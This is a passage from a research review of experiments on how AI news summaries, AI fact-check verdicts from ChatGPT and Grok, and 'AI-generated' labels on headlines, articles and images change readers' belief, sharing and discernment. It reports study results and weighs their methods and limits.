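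When an AI summary of the news is wrong, readers blame the publisher as well as the AI company. The EBU report cites a separate BBC survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Respondents held both the AI company and the news brand responsible. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* describes another survey, of 2,000 people in the UK, in which most looked to government and regulators to govern AI but still held media brands directly responsible.

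Blaming the publisher is understandable when the display doesn't show where an error was introduced. It could also do further harm, because someone who trusts the BBC less after a false alert may then doubt its accurate reports. But these surveys only asked people how they would react. To measure the loss of trust, researchers would need to show some readers a false AI summary and then test how much they believe the publisher's true stories.

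### Verdicts on other people's headlines

In the cases so far, AI wrote the claims that readers had to judge, but it can also attach a verdict to a headline someone else wrote. A false summary spreads a new false claim, often under a trusted name, while a wrong verdict can make readers doubt a true story or make a false one look confirmed. Unlike Apple's permanent line, verdicts differ from one headline to the next, so accurate ones could help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

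DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether they do. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some saw a ChatGPT fact-check below each one, some could click to reveal it, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The model was GPT-3.5, which was often unsure about recent events:

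| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| False | 4 | 18 | 18% |

A reader who followed these verdicts, rejecting every headline that ChatGPT called false and believing the rest, would have accepted 16 of the 20 true headlines and only two of the 20 false ones. Yet participants who had to see the verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no fact-checks. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

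The harm described in the paper's title came from two kinds of verdict. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. The rise is more reasonable than it looks, because most of the headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true. But participants could not have known this, and two headlines are too few to support a general conclusion.

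Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same gain. Because the checkers differed in how often they gave a clear, correct answer, as well as in whether they were human, the experiment doesn't show that readers would ignore an AI checker that reliably confirmed true stories.

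Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts opened slightly more than half of them. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline if they had opened a verdict that correctly called it false than if they hadn't. DeVerna and colleagues warn that the verdicts may not have caused this difference, since people may have opened verdicts on headlines they already found plausible.

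### Political leaning and the judge's name

Short labels may be easier to use than a paragraph of fact-checking. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how accurate 21 political headlines were and how likely they would be to share them. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. A second group saw political bias ratings from the news-comparison service Ground News, a third saw those ratings reversed, and a fourth saw no label.

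Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's did. ChatGPT's labels raised willingness to share the most. The Ground News labels rated political bias, while ChatGPT's rated accuracy, so any difference in their effects could come from what was rated as much as from the source of the rating.

Ground News ratings had the most effect when they favoured the participant's own side, and they had less effect on conservatives. Reactions to ChatGPT's labels differed less between parties, although politics still mattered. Participants rated headlines from their own side as more accurate when ChatGPT labelled them accurate, and as much less accurate when it labelled them inaccurate. Liberals reacted most strongly to negative labels, and conservatives reacted less. When the label was "somewhat accurate", participants were nearly twice as likely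 to share headlines from their own side as headlines from the other, which suggests that partisanship has more influence when the verdict is vague.

Headlines labelled accurate received far higher ratings than headlines labelled inaccurate, but that gap overstates the label's effect. ChatGPT assessed the headlines itself, and those it called accurate may have been more believable even without a label. The tests of political differences also treated some 5,000 ratings from about 240 people as independent, so it is hard to know how reliable those differences are. Hoq and colleagues measured how far labels move belief, but they did not check the ratings against whether the headlines were true, so the study does not show whether readers became better at judging the news.

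Users of the social network X can ask for a verdict by replying to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" Grok, the platform's chatbot, usually answers within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If professionals differ that often, many of these posts have no agreed answer against which to score Grok or its readers.

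Grok confirms posts far more readily than GPT-3.5 did. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Of the queried posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. Its verdicts may be wrong, though Perplexity agreed with 84% of a sample of the "true" ones and 80% of a sample of the "false" ones.

Community Notes, X's older system, rarely helps readers who doubt an accurate post. Volunteers write corrections that appear under a post once enough other contributors rate them helpful, but the rules don't allow a note to appear if it confirms that the post is accurate. Volunteers had still written 2,981 such notes on the queried posts. Only 3.3% of the posts carried a visible note of any kind. The human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment worked mainly by confirming true headlines, so an AI fact-checker that does this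 accurately could help readers whom Community Notes doesn't. Its reach may be limited, however, because other research that Wack and Warren cite found that Grok's replies often have small audiences.

Readers often have little besides Grok's name to judge a verdict by. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. However, participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a verdict came from Grok, while verdicts from Perplexity produced no such split. People who ask Grok for verdicts also lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic.

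## What an "AI-generated" label does to belief in text

An "AI-generated" label is a process label, which describes only how someone produced the content. A harm label, such as a fact-check verdict, warns readers that content is false or could mislead. Readers may still reasonably treat a process label as a clue to whether a claim is true if they think AI text is less reliable than other text. In most of the larger experiments, process labels slightly lowered accuracy ratings for true and false text alike. They have done little to make text less persuasive.

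### The first experiments on headlines

In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022), Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues ran two experiments with 4,034 Americans before the release of ChatGPT. Participants rated real headlines about COVID-19, half of them true, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). A tag attributed each headline to a human or an AI reporter.

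In the first experiment, each participant saw only one kind of tag, and the AI tag lowered ratings by 0.076 points on a four-point scale. In the second, participants saw both kinds, and the AI tag lowered ratings by 0.145 points. These differences are 2.5% and 4.8% of the scale's range, not the 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points that Longoni and colleagues report. The effect was small but consistent, with the AI tag lowering the ratings of 41 of the 42 headlines in the first experiment and all 20 in the second.

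The tag lowered participants' trust in true and false news about the pandemic by about the same amount, so it did almost nothing to help them tell the two apart. In the first experiment, it lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.068 points and ratings of false ones by 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, it lowered them by 0.140 and 0.143 points.

These experiments differ from ordinary labelling in two ways. They compared an AI tag with a human tag, whereas most posts online have neither. The researchers also told participants that AI reporters worked with "limited to no human intervention", which few newsrooms would say of their own use of AI.

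Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, addressed both problems in two studies with 4,976 participants. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Each headline had two versions, the original and one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy and half rated how likely they were to share the posts, both on six-point scales.

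Labelling the AI-written headlines as "AI-generated" lowered the two kinds of rating by 0.17 points on average, and by similar amounts for true and false headlines. Labelling false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much, so participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

The evidence that the label reduces sharing is weaker than the evidence that it reduces perceived accuracy. In the main test of the first study, accuracy ratings fell by 0.21 points and sharing intentions by 0.12, but only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The second study had the same pattern, with falls of 0.12 and 0.10. Sharing intentions had little room to fall, because the average in the first study was only 2.29 out of 6.

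Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage. When Altay and Gilardi put the AI label on some headlines that people had written, ratings of those headlines fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group, which shows that participants were reacting to the label rather than to anything they had noticed in the writing.

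### The assumption of full automation

"AI-generated" could mean that software corrected a journalist's grammar or that it ran the whole operation. Altay and Gilardi suspected that readers assumed the latter, and designed their second study to find out. They divided 3,003 American and British participants into five groups. One saw no labels and one saw labels with no explanation. The other three saw the same labels after reading one of these definitions, which they then had to identify in a quick test:

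| Definition | What the journalist did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Chose the topic and wrote the article | Improved clarity and style |
| Medium | Chose the topic and supplied sources | Wrote a first draft |
| Strong | Nothing mentioned | Chose the topic and wrote the whole article |

If readers already assume full automation, the strong definition should not change the label's effect, while the weak and medium definitions should shrink it. The results fit that prediction. Compared with no label, an unexplained label lowered ratings by 0.10 points and a label with the strong definition lowered them by 0.08. Labels with the weak or medium definition had no detectable effect.

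The study does not show which part of the definition mattered. The strong definition differed from the medium one in both who chose the topic and how much the AI wrote. When asked what "AI-generated" means, participants mostly agreed that AI had written the whole article (5.11 out of 7) and tended to disagree that it had chosen the topic (3.29), so the writing is the more likely cause. Readers given the weak or medium definition also learned that a journalist was involved, which may have reassured them because someone was accountable for the article, however much of it the AI had written.

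*Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment with 415 participants. It compared the labels AI-"generated", AI-"assisted" and AI-"influenced". Readers found a message least credible when it was labeled "generated" and most credible when it was labeled "influenced".

Readers who take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean full automation are often wrong about how journalists used AI to produce the story, and this mistake lowers their confidence in it. A label with an accurate definition would avoid this if people read the definition. Altay and Gilardi made sure their participants read it, but a social network can't ensure that its users do.

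### A full article about a policy

In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, putting a label at the end of a whole article lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy but did not detectably change their support for universal basic income.

Settled political opinions are unlikely to explain the unchanged support, because the choice of article did affect people's views in the same experiment. Half of the participants read a one-sided article titled "UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK", and the rest read a balanced one. Support for the policy was 0.30 points higher among readers of the one-sided article when the articles had no AI label, and 0.31 points higher when they had one. The label did not weaken the article's effect, even though it made people rate the text as less accurate.

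Half of the participants first read a short introduction to generative AI and its use in news. Of those asked, 53% had heard little or nothing about the subject or weren't sure. The label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.243 points among people who had not read the introduction, but by only about 0.08 points among those who had.

Unfamiliarity with AI may explain part of the gap, as Wang and colleagues suspect. But people who had read the introduction not only rated the labelled article about 0.11 points higher than those who hadn't, they also rated the unlabelled one about 0.05 points lower, though the second difference could be due to chance. Some of them may have suspected that AI wrote the unlabelled article too. If people come to suspect that AI wrote everything they read, a label will give them less information, and its effect will shrink even if they trust AI no more than before.

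### Persuasion with and without a label

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read an argument of about 100 words on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants were told that the author was "an expert AI model", some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. They rated their agreement with the policy position from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

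The arguments moved people by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Adjusted for topic and starting views, the AI label's effect compared with no label had a 95% confidence interval of −1.73 to +1.96 points. If the label reduced the arguments' persuasive effect, it probably did so by no more than about a fifth.

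The comparison with the human label is less clear-cut. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not accepted the stated authorship, the AI label's disadvantage against the human label grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, which was close to significant. Among participants above the median age, it was 3.13 points. The comparison with unlabelled text is more relevant to a law that requires labels on AI text, because human writers would not have to label theirs.

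Disbelief in the label doesn't explain the result. Gallegos and colleagues counted 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group as believing the stated authorship. However, these counts are generous because they include participants who had not wondered who wrote the text until the researchers asked, according to the appendix to their 2025 preprint.

Misleading text can also influence readers whether it is attributed to a person or to an AI. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found this with a text about trickle-down economics. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health research, describes an experiment in which the perceived source did matter. After 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, belief in the theories fell further among those who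 thought they were talking to a human.

### Why the accuracy results differ

Neither Gallegos and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues found that a label changed readers' final positions on the policy, but their results on perceived accuracy conflict. The table converts each result to a percentage of the rating scale's range so that scales of different lengths can be compared.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in accuracy rating | 95% interval |
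|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one kind of tag | AI vs human | −2.5% | −3.5 to −1.6 |
| Longoni and colleagues, both kinds | AI vs human | −4.8% | −5.8 to −3.9 |
| Altay and Gilardi, first study | AI vs none | −4.2% | −6.6 to −1.6 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second study | AI vs none | −2.4% | −4.0 to −0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | AI vs none | −4.1% | −5.8 to −2.4 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI vs none | −0.4% | −2.7 to +2.0 |
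| Gallegos and colleagues | AI vs human | −1.2% | −3.5 to +1.1 |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues could have missed a drop as small as the one in Altay and Gilardi's second study. Its result is harder to reconcile with the average drop that Wang and colleagues found, so some difference between the experiments probably matters too.

The label's position is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. Gallegos and colleagues made their label prominent. Before reading, participants were told that the text came from an expert AI model and picked one of ten numbered models, and the number they picked then appeared above the argument. Wang and colleagues put a sentence and a small icon below the article. If a more prominent label had a stronger effect, Gallegos and colleagues should have found the larger drop. Choosing a model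 might have made people feel more favourable towards it, but nobody has tested that.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the word "expert" may have offset distrust of AI, but their data count somewhat against this. If the word alone could add four points to an accuracy rating, text attributed to a human policy expert should have scored well above the unlabelled text. The difference was 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from −1.48 to +3.15. The word could still raise ratings more for an AI than for a person, because readers may assume that a person writing about policy already knows the subject.

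It also seems not to matter whether the text argues for a policy or reports news about it. In the British experiment, the label's effect on accuracy was about the same for the one-sided article as for the balanced one. The evidence in a text may matter more. Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o include two sources of data and an expert quotation in every argument. A headline contains no such evidence, and the British article named almost no sources, so readers had less to judge by apart from the label.

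Two other findings support this explanation. The review of health research describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages less persuasive, but strong arguments partly made up for it. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted labelled news articles less, but the drop was much smaller when they could see a list of the sources the AI had used. A direct test would give some readers a well-sourced text and others a version without sources, and label half the copies of each.

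Growing familiarity with AI can't explain the difference by itself, because the other two experiments took place within about four months of Altay and Gilardi's second study, which ran in March 2024. The samples did differ in their experience with AI. About 39% of participants in the American persuasion experiment used chatbots at least weekly, whereas a survey of the British public at around the same time put weekly use of ChatGPT at 7%. But Altay and Gilardi recruited from Prolific, the same online panel that Gallegos and colleagues used, and still found a drop. Within the persuasion experiment, people with more experience of AI did not react differently to the label. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, an account of the experiment with 415 participants, reports that knowledge of AI affected credibility judgements less than the researchers had expected.

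All of these experiments are more than two years old. Far more people use chatbots today, and the systems make different mistakes, so the effect could now be larger or smaller. Altay and Gilardi expected it to grow if people came to associate AI with misleading content and to shrink if AI writing became normal.

### Reviews of many experiments

A meta-analysis of 31 studies comparing AI labels with human labels on news found that the AI label reduced the credibility of both the message and its source by a small but statistically significant amount.

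Licenji and Hoxha (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*. They reviewed 47 studies of news and found no consistent penalty, since most comparisons showed no difference between news attributed to AI and news attributed to people. Only ten of the studies specifically tested disclosure labels. Readers were more likely to doubt the news when a label implied full automation and did not mention human oversight, which fits Altay and Gilardi's explanation.

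The two reviews are compatible if the effect is real but small. Longoni and colleagues found drops of 0.07 and 0.14 SD. If each person gives one rating, an experiment needs about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. Smaller studies will usually report no significant difference even when there is one, so a review that counts significant results will find no consistent effect. A meta-analysis pools the results, which makes a small average effect easier to detect. Licenji and Hoxha did not pool results because the studies differed so much in labels, topics and questions.

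An average can also hide differences between settings. A publisher can't use a 2% penalty for a bare label on a headline to predict the effect of putting "drafted with AI, checked by our editors" on a well-sourced article.

### An experiment in which labels helped false claims

Lin and Zhang reported a more worrying result in the *Journal of Science Communication* in March 2026. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about health and food safety in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. The 433 Chinese participants rated the credibility of all eight from 1 to 5. Each post appeared either without a label or under a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

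Lin and Zhang found that the label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones, the opposite of what they had predicted. Their coefficients seem to imply a rise of about 0.7 points for false posts, or 18% of the scale's range, which is several times larger than any effect in the table above.

If this result is right, the label made readers worse at telling true from false, which is more serious than making them a little warier of everything. But the result needs replication, because the experiment used only eight posts and no comparable study has found the same pattern. Longoni and colleagues found similar drops for true and false headlines, as did Altay and Gilardi. *When the news comes from a bot* (2025) found in three experiments that readers rated content lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it was accurate.

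Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, also compared labelled and unlabelled posts, some accurate and some not. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that they found no significant effect of the label.

Lin and Zhang attribute the rise in belief in false posts to the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective, and the fall in belief in accurate posts to a stereotype of AI as competent but cold. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it is unclear why readers would apply one idea to false posts and the other to accurate ones. They also suggest that Chinese audiences are more favourable to AI than Western ones. That could explain why a label would raise belief in general, but not why it would do so only for false claims.

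A simpler possibility is that the label distracted people from the content. Lin and Zhang chose accurate posts that readers in a pilot study found credible and false posts that they found doubtful. Paying less attention to the content could therefore have pushed ratings of both kinds of post towards the middle of the scale. A follow-up could test this by including false posts that most readers believe. If distraction is the cause, the label should lower belief in those posts.

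### The effect on the author's reputation

An AI label can make readers think less of whoever published a text even if they still accept what it says, so accuracy ratings alone don't capture its full effect. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the people and organisations that disclosed it, because readers saw their conduct as less legitimate. In a study by Rae, also described there, an AI label didn't change trust in the quality of the text but made the writer seem less qualified.

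An "AI-generated" label can make readers believe a text less, which gives publishers a reason not to disclose their use of AI, especially since readers seldom detect AI writing unaided. But publishers risk losing trust if readers find out later. *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. When the use of AI was disclosed at the start, participants found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. When participants learned about the AI only afterwards, they judged the source much less trustworthy and less transparent.

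## How the wording and size of a label matter, and what happens to unlabelled posts

The text experiments mostly tested a single label, "AI-generated", on content that the researchers had asked people to read. Social networks mainly label pictures and videos, which people scroll past quickly, and they have to choose the label's wording and size. They also fail to label many of the AI images they host, which may change how much people trust unlabelled posts.

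A platform can put a process label such as "AI-generated" on any AI image whose origin it can detect, including jokes and art. A harm label such as "misleading" requires somebody to judge what each post claims. *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) describes a five-country study suggesting that people recognise the difference. Participants took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that content was misleading. They took "AI-generated" to describe how content was produced, but the label did not prompt them to consider whether it was true.

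### What the label says

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

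In the first experiment, one group saw no label and four groups saw a small banner below the image. The banners read "AI-generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False", each with a short explanation. "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference from "AI-generated" was statistically significant for "Manipulated" but not for "False".

In the second experiment, banners described how the image was made, warned that it "could mislead people", or did both. The table shows how much each banner changed belief compared with no label, in standard deviations (SD).

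| Process wording | No warning | With "could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison group) | −0.21 |
| "edited or digitally altered" | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| "generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.23 | −0.34 |

The two figures for combined labels come directly from Wittenberg and colleagues, and the other three are derived from the average effects they report. In the second experiment, adding the warning to the AI label lowered belief by about a further 0.11 SD. Only part of the difference between the 0.14 SD in the first experiment and the 0.34 SD in the second can be attributed to the warning, because the plain AI label also had a larger effect in the second experiment.

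The plain AI label did not detectably change willingness to share in either experiment (it fell by 0.04 and 0.07 SD). The other three labels in the first experiment each reduced it, by roughly 0.19 SD on average. Effects on sharing were smaller in the second experiment, and many were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that a process label suits platforms that only want to tell people where an image came from, and that a harm label or a combined one may work better against misinformation.

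Participants drew conclusions about whether content was true even from labels that mentioned only AI. This is more reasonable for images than for text. A photograph of an event is evidence that the event happened, and learning that the photograph is synthetic removes that evidence. But learning that AI wrote an argument about college athletes' pay doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

Because every image in these experiments was misleading, the researchers could not measure discernment.

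Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, also included real photographs. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics, and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six of the pictures were authentic and six were made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

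The two labels had almost the same effect, lowering perceived authenticity by 0.27 and 0.28 SD. But the "Misleading" label also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment tested only what a warning adds to a process label. It found no additional effect, though its estimates are too imprecise to rule out the 0.11 SD that the warning added in the American experiment.

### How visible the label is

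Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they had not noticed the banner at first, even though they had only one post to look at. People scrolling through a feed are more likely to miss it.

In late 2024, Lockhart and Tessono tested labels on copies of people's own Facebook feeds. The 2,472 Canadian participants installed a browser extension that copied the first 50 posts from their feed and added two AI-generated ones. They then scrolled through the copy as they normally would. The design was split equally between three conditions: no label on the AI posts, a small disclaimer at the top of each, or a full-screen cover that participants had to remove before seeing the post.

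| | No label | Full-screen cover |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered seeing the first AI post | 46% | 39% |
| Remembered seeing the second AI post | 67% | 43% |
| Said the labelling was effective | 39% | 60% |

The small disclaimer had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants who saw it were as likely to call the labelling effective as participants who saw no label. Of those who saw no label, 39% called the labelling effective, which suggests that many of them answered the question without much thought.

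Among people who remembered the posts, neither label changed how accurate they thought the posts were or how willing they were to share them. The cover worked by keeping people from seeing the posts. It could protect people from deceptive images, but if a platform put it on everything made with AI, it would also hide harmless ones.

Lockhart and Tessono call small labels "functionally ineffective", which is stronger than their data support. If the three groups were equal in size, only about 380 people in the unlabelled group remembered the first post and about 550 remembered the second. Comparisons between groups of that size could easily miss a drop of 0.14 SD, the effect of the plain AI label in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment. The comparison for the full-screen cover has a further weakness, because people who chose to remove the cover may differ from those who didn't.

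The same report describes an experiment in which 1,500 people saw false posts about the war in Ukraine. A footnote and a blur filter reduced engagement about equally. Both labels warned of misinformation rather than AI, so a small notice may be enough when it warns people that something is wrong with the content.

Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs in *Labeling Synthetic Content*. The designs differed in tone, icon and colour, position and amount of detail. The 911 participants rated eight images, four of them real and four made or edited with AI. Each labelled group saw one design on all eight images, including the real ones.

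Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs, all of which made people more likely to think that the images came from AI. The words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image had the largest effect. People trusted a different design most, a detailed description in the style of Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording an image's origin. It scored 3.44 out of 5 for trust, compared with 3.00 for the least trusted design. The designs differed in several features at once, so the results don't show whether the detail, the wording or the position accounted for the extra trust.

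None of the label designs detectably changed how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share the images. As in some of the text experiments, these answers had little room to fall. Without a label, the average likelihood of liking an image was below 2 on the five-point scale.

### Posts that platforms fail to label

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined how four platforms labelled AI content in August and September 2026. On YouTube and Instagram, some labels appeared only in the post's description, which took one or two clicks to open, so readers who didn't open it would not see the label, however it was worded.

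Platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified in searches on sensitive topics. The researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, mostly by searching for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 of them by hand. They counted any realistic image or video that could pass for genuine as a deepfake. They could count only the fakes they recognised, so the rate for more convincing ones is unknown.

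They also made images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to all four platforms. Most of the files contained standard machine-readable signs of their origin, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. This was better than in earlier tests. But the platforms also removed most of the machine-readable signs, which makes it harder for the next platform to recognise a copy as AI-made.

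Labelling only some AI-generated posts could make people trust the unlabelled ones too much. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and co-authors found a similar problem with fact-checks and named it the "implied truth effect". When some headlines carried a warning, people believed the headlines without one slightly more, perhaps because they assumed fact-checkers had approved them. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in labelled headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unlabelled ones by 0.011. In the second, both effects were larger because the labels were more prominent.

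When a platform labels some AI images, readers are justified in trusting the unlabelled ones a little more. Suppose 20% of the images in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of those and never labels a real photograph by mistake. An unlabelled image then has a 14% chance of being AI-made, compared with 20% if the platform labelled nothing. If it labelled 90% of the AI images, the chance would be about 2%. Readers are mistaken if they trust unlabelled images as though the platform labelled nearly all AI images when it labels only a third.

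The calculation assumes that the platform misses AI images at random. But someone who wants to deceive people can choose not to disclose that they used AI and remove the hidden signs by taking a screenshot. The AI images that escape labelling may therefore be more deceptive than average, and an unlabelled post deserves less trust than the calculation suggests.

In the German experiment, people who saw labels on some pictures rated the unlabelled ones 0.019 points more authentic on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 SD), an increase about a fifth the size of the drop for labelled pictures. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011), though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

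If the estimates are right, labelling did more good than harm in this experiment. People rightly became more confident in real photographs, and the gap between their ratings of real and AI pictures grew by about 0.06 points even though half of the AI pictures had no label. The balance would be worse on a platform that labels fewer AI pictures. It would also be worse if the small rise in ratings of unlabelled AI pictures is real, since a deceptive picture can reach millions of people.

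Two other studies disagree about how strong the effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, based on two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this for political images. Its explanation is that two opposite effects of labels roughly cancelled out. Labels imply that later pictures without a label are genuine, but they also remind people that fakes exist and make them more suspicious in general.

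### Real photographs with false claims, and wrong labels

A process label, meaning a label for how an image was made, is a poor guide to whether a post is true, because AI images can illustrate true stories and real photographs can illustrate false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April 2025 with 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union.

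Each participant saw 24 posts and said whether the claim in each was true. There were six posts for each combination of real or AI image and true or false claim. One post, for example, paired a real photograph with a false report of an unknown species in Chernobyl, while another paired an AI image with a true report that Lady Gaga would appear in the series *Wednesday*. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, so some real photographs had the label and some AI images lacked it.

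| Post | Correct answers in the two labelled groups, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, real image | Fewer |
| True claim, real image | No detectable difference |

The label made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. They judged those claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But the label also made them doubt more true claims with AI images and believe more false claims with real photographs. They seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that a claim was true.

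Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Discernment, measured with a score from signal detection theory, fell from 0.47 in the control group to 0.41 with labels. The drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the control group's low score shows that participants found the task hard even without labels.

In the experiment, exactly half of the AI images accompanied true claims, so relying on the label to judge a claim was a mistake. If AI images on a real platform mostly accompany false claims, relying on the label would improve people's judgements. The researchers also could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they created others by taking AI images from false posts and rewriting the captions to make them true.

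People still relied on labels when a third of the labels were wrong. They believed more of the claims shown with AI images, whether true or false, than the correctly labelled group did, because some of those images had no label. The mislabelling did not detectably affect how well they judged claims shown with real photographs, but each participant saw only four real photographs with a false label.

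People expect to react differently. In earlier focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held with 18 people, many said they would lose confidence in the labels if they came across wrong ones. That protects people only if they can recognise a wrong label. *It Works When It Works* found that a label makes people think a human was less involved in making an image, whether or not the image came from AI. A false label on a news photograph could therefore lead people to dismiss real evidence.

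The studies also differ on whether readers who doubt an image go on to doubt the claim beside it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels made people less likely to believe true posts and less willing to share them. *It Works When It Works* found that labels had no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. The first result matches that of Höltervennhoff and colleagues and comes from a large sample, so a platform that labels AI pictures should expect readers to believe accurate posts that use them at least somewhat less.

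One possible remedy is to label genuine content as well. In Pennycook's experiments, a "verified" label on some headlines removed the implied truth effect, since readers no longer took a missing warning to mean that a headline had passed a check. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "human-made" label might do the same for pictures.

An ordinary photo credit slightly reduces readers' suspicion that a real photograph is AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article about protests in California with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. When the real photograph had no credit, 47.2% of readers said it was AI-generated, compared with 42.9% when the agency's credit appeared below it. Readers were about as likely to suspect the unlabelled AI image (45.8%) as the uncredited photograph,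 so they could not tell the two apart by eye.

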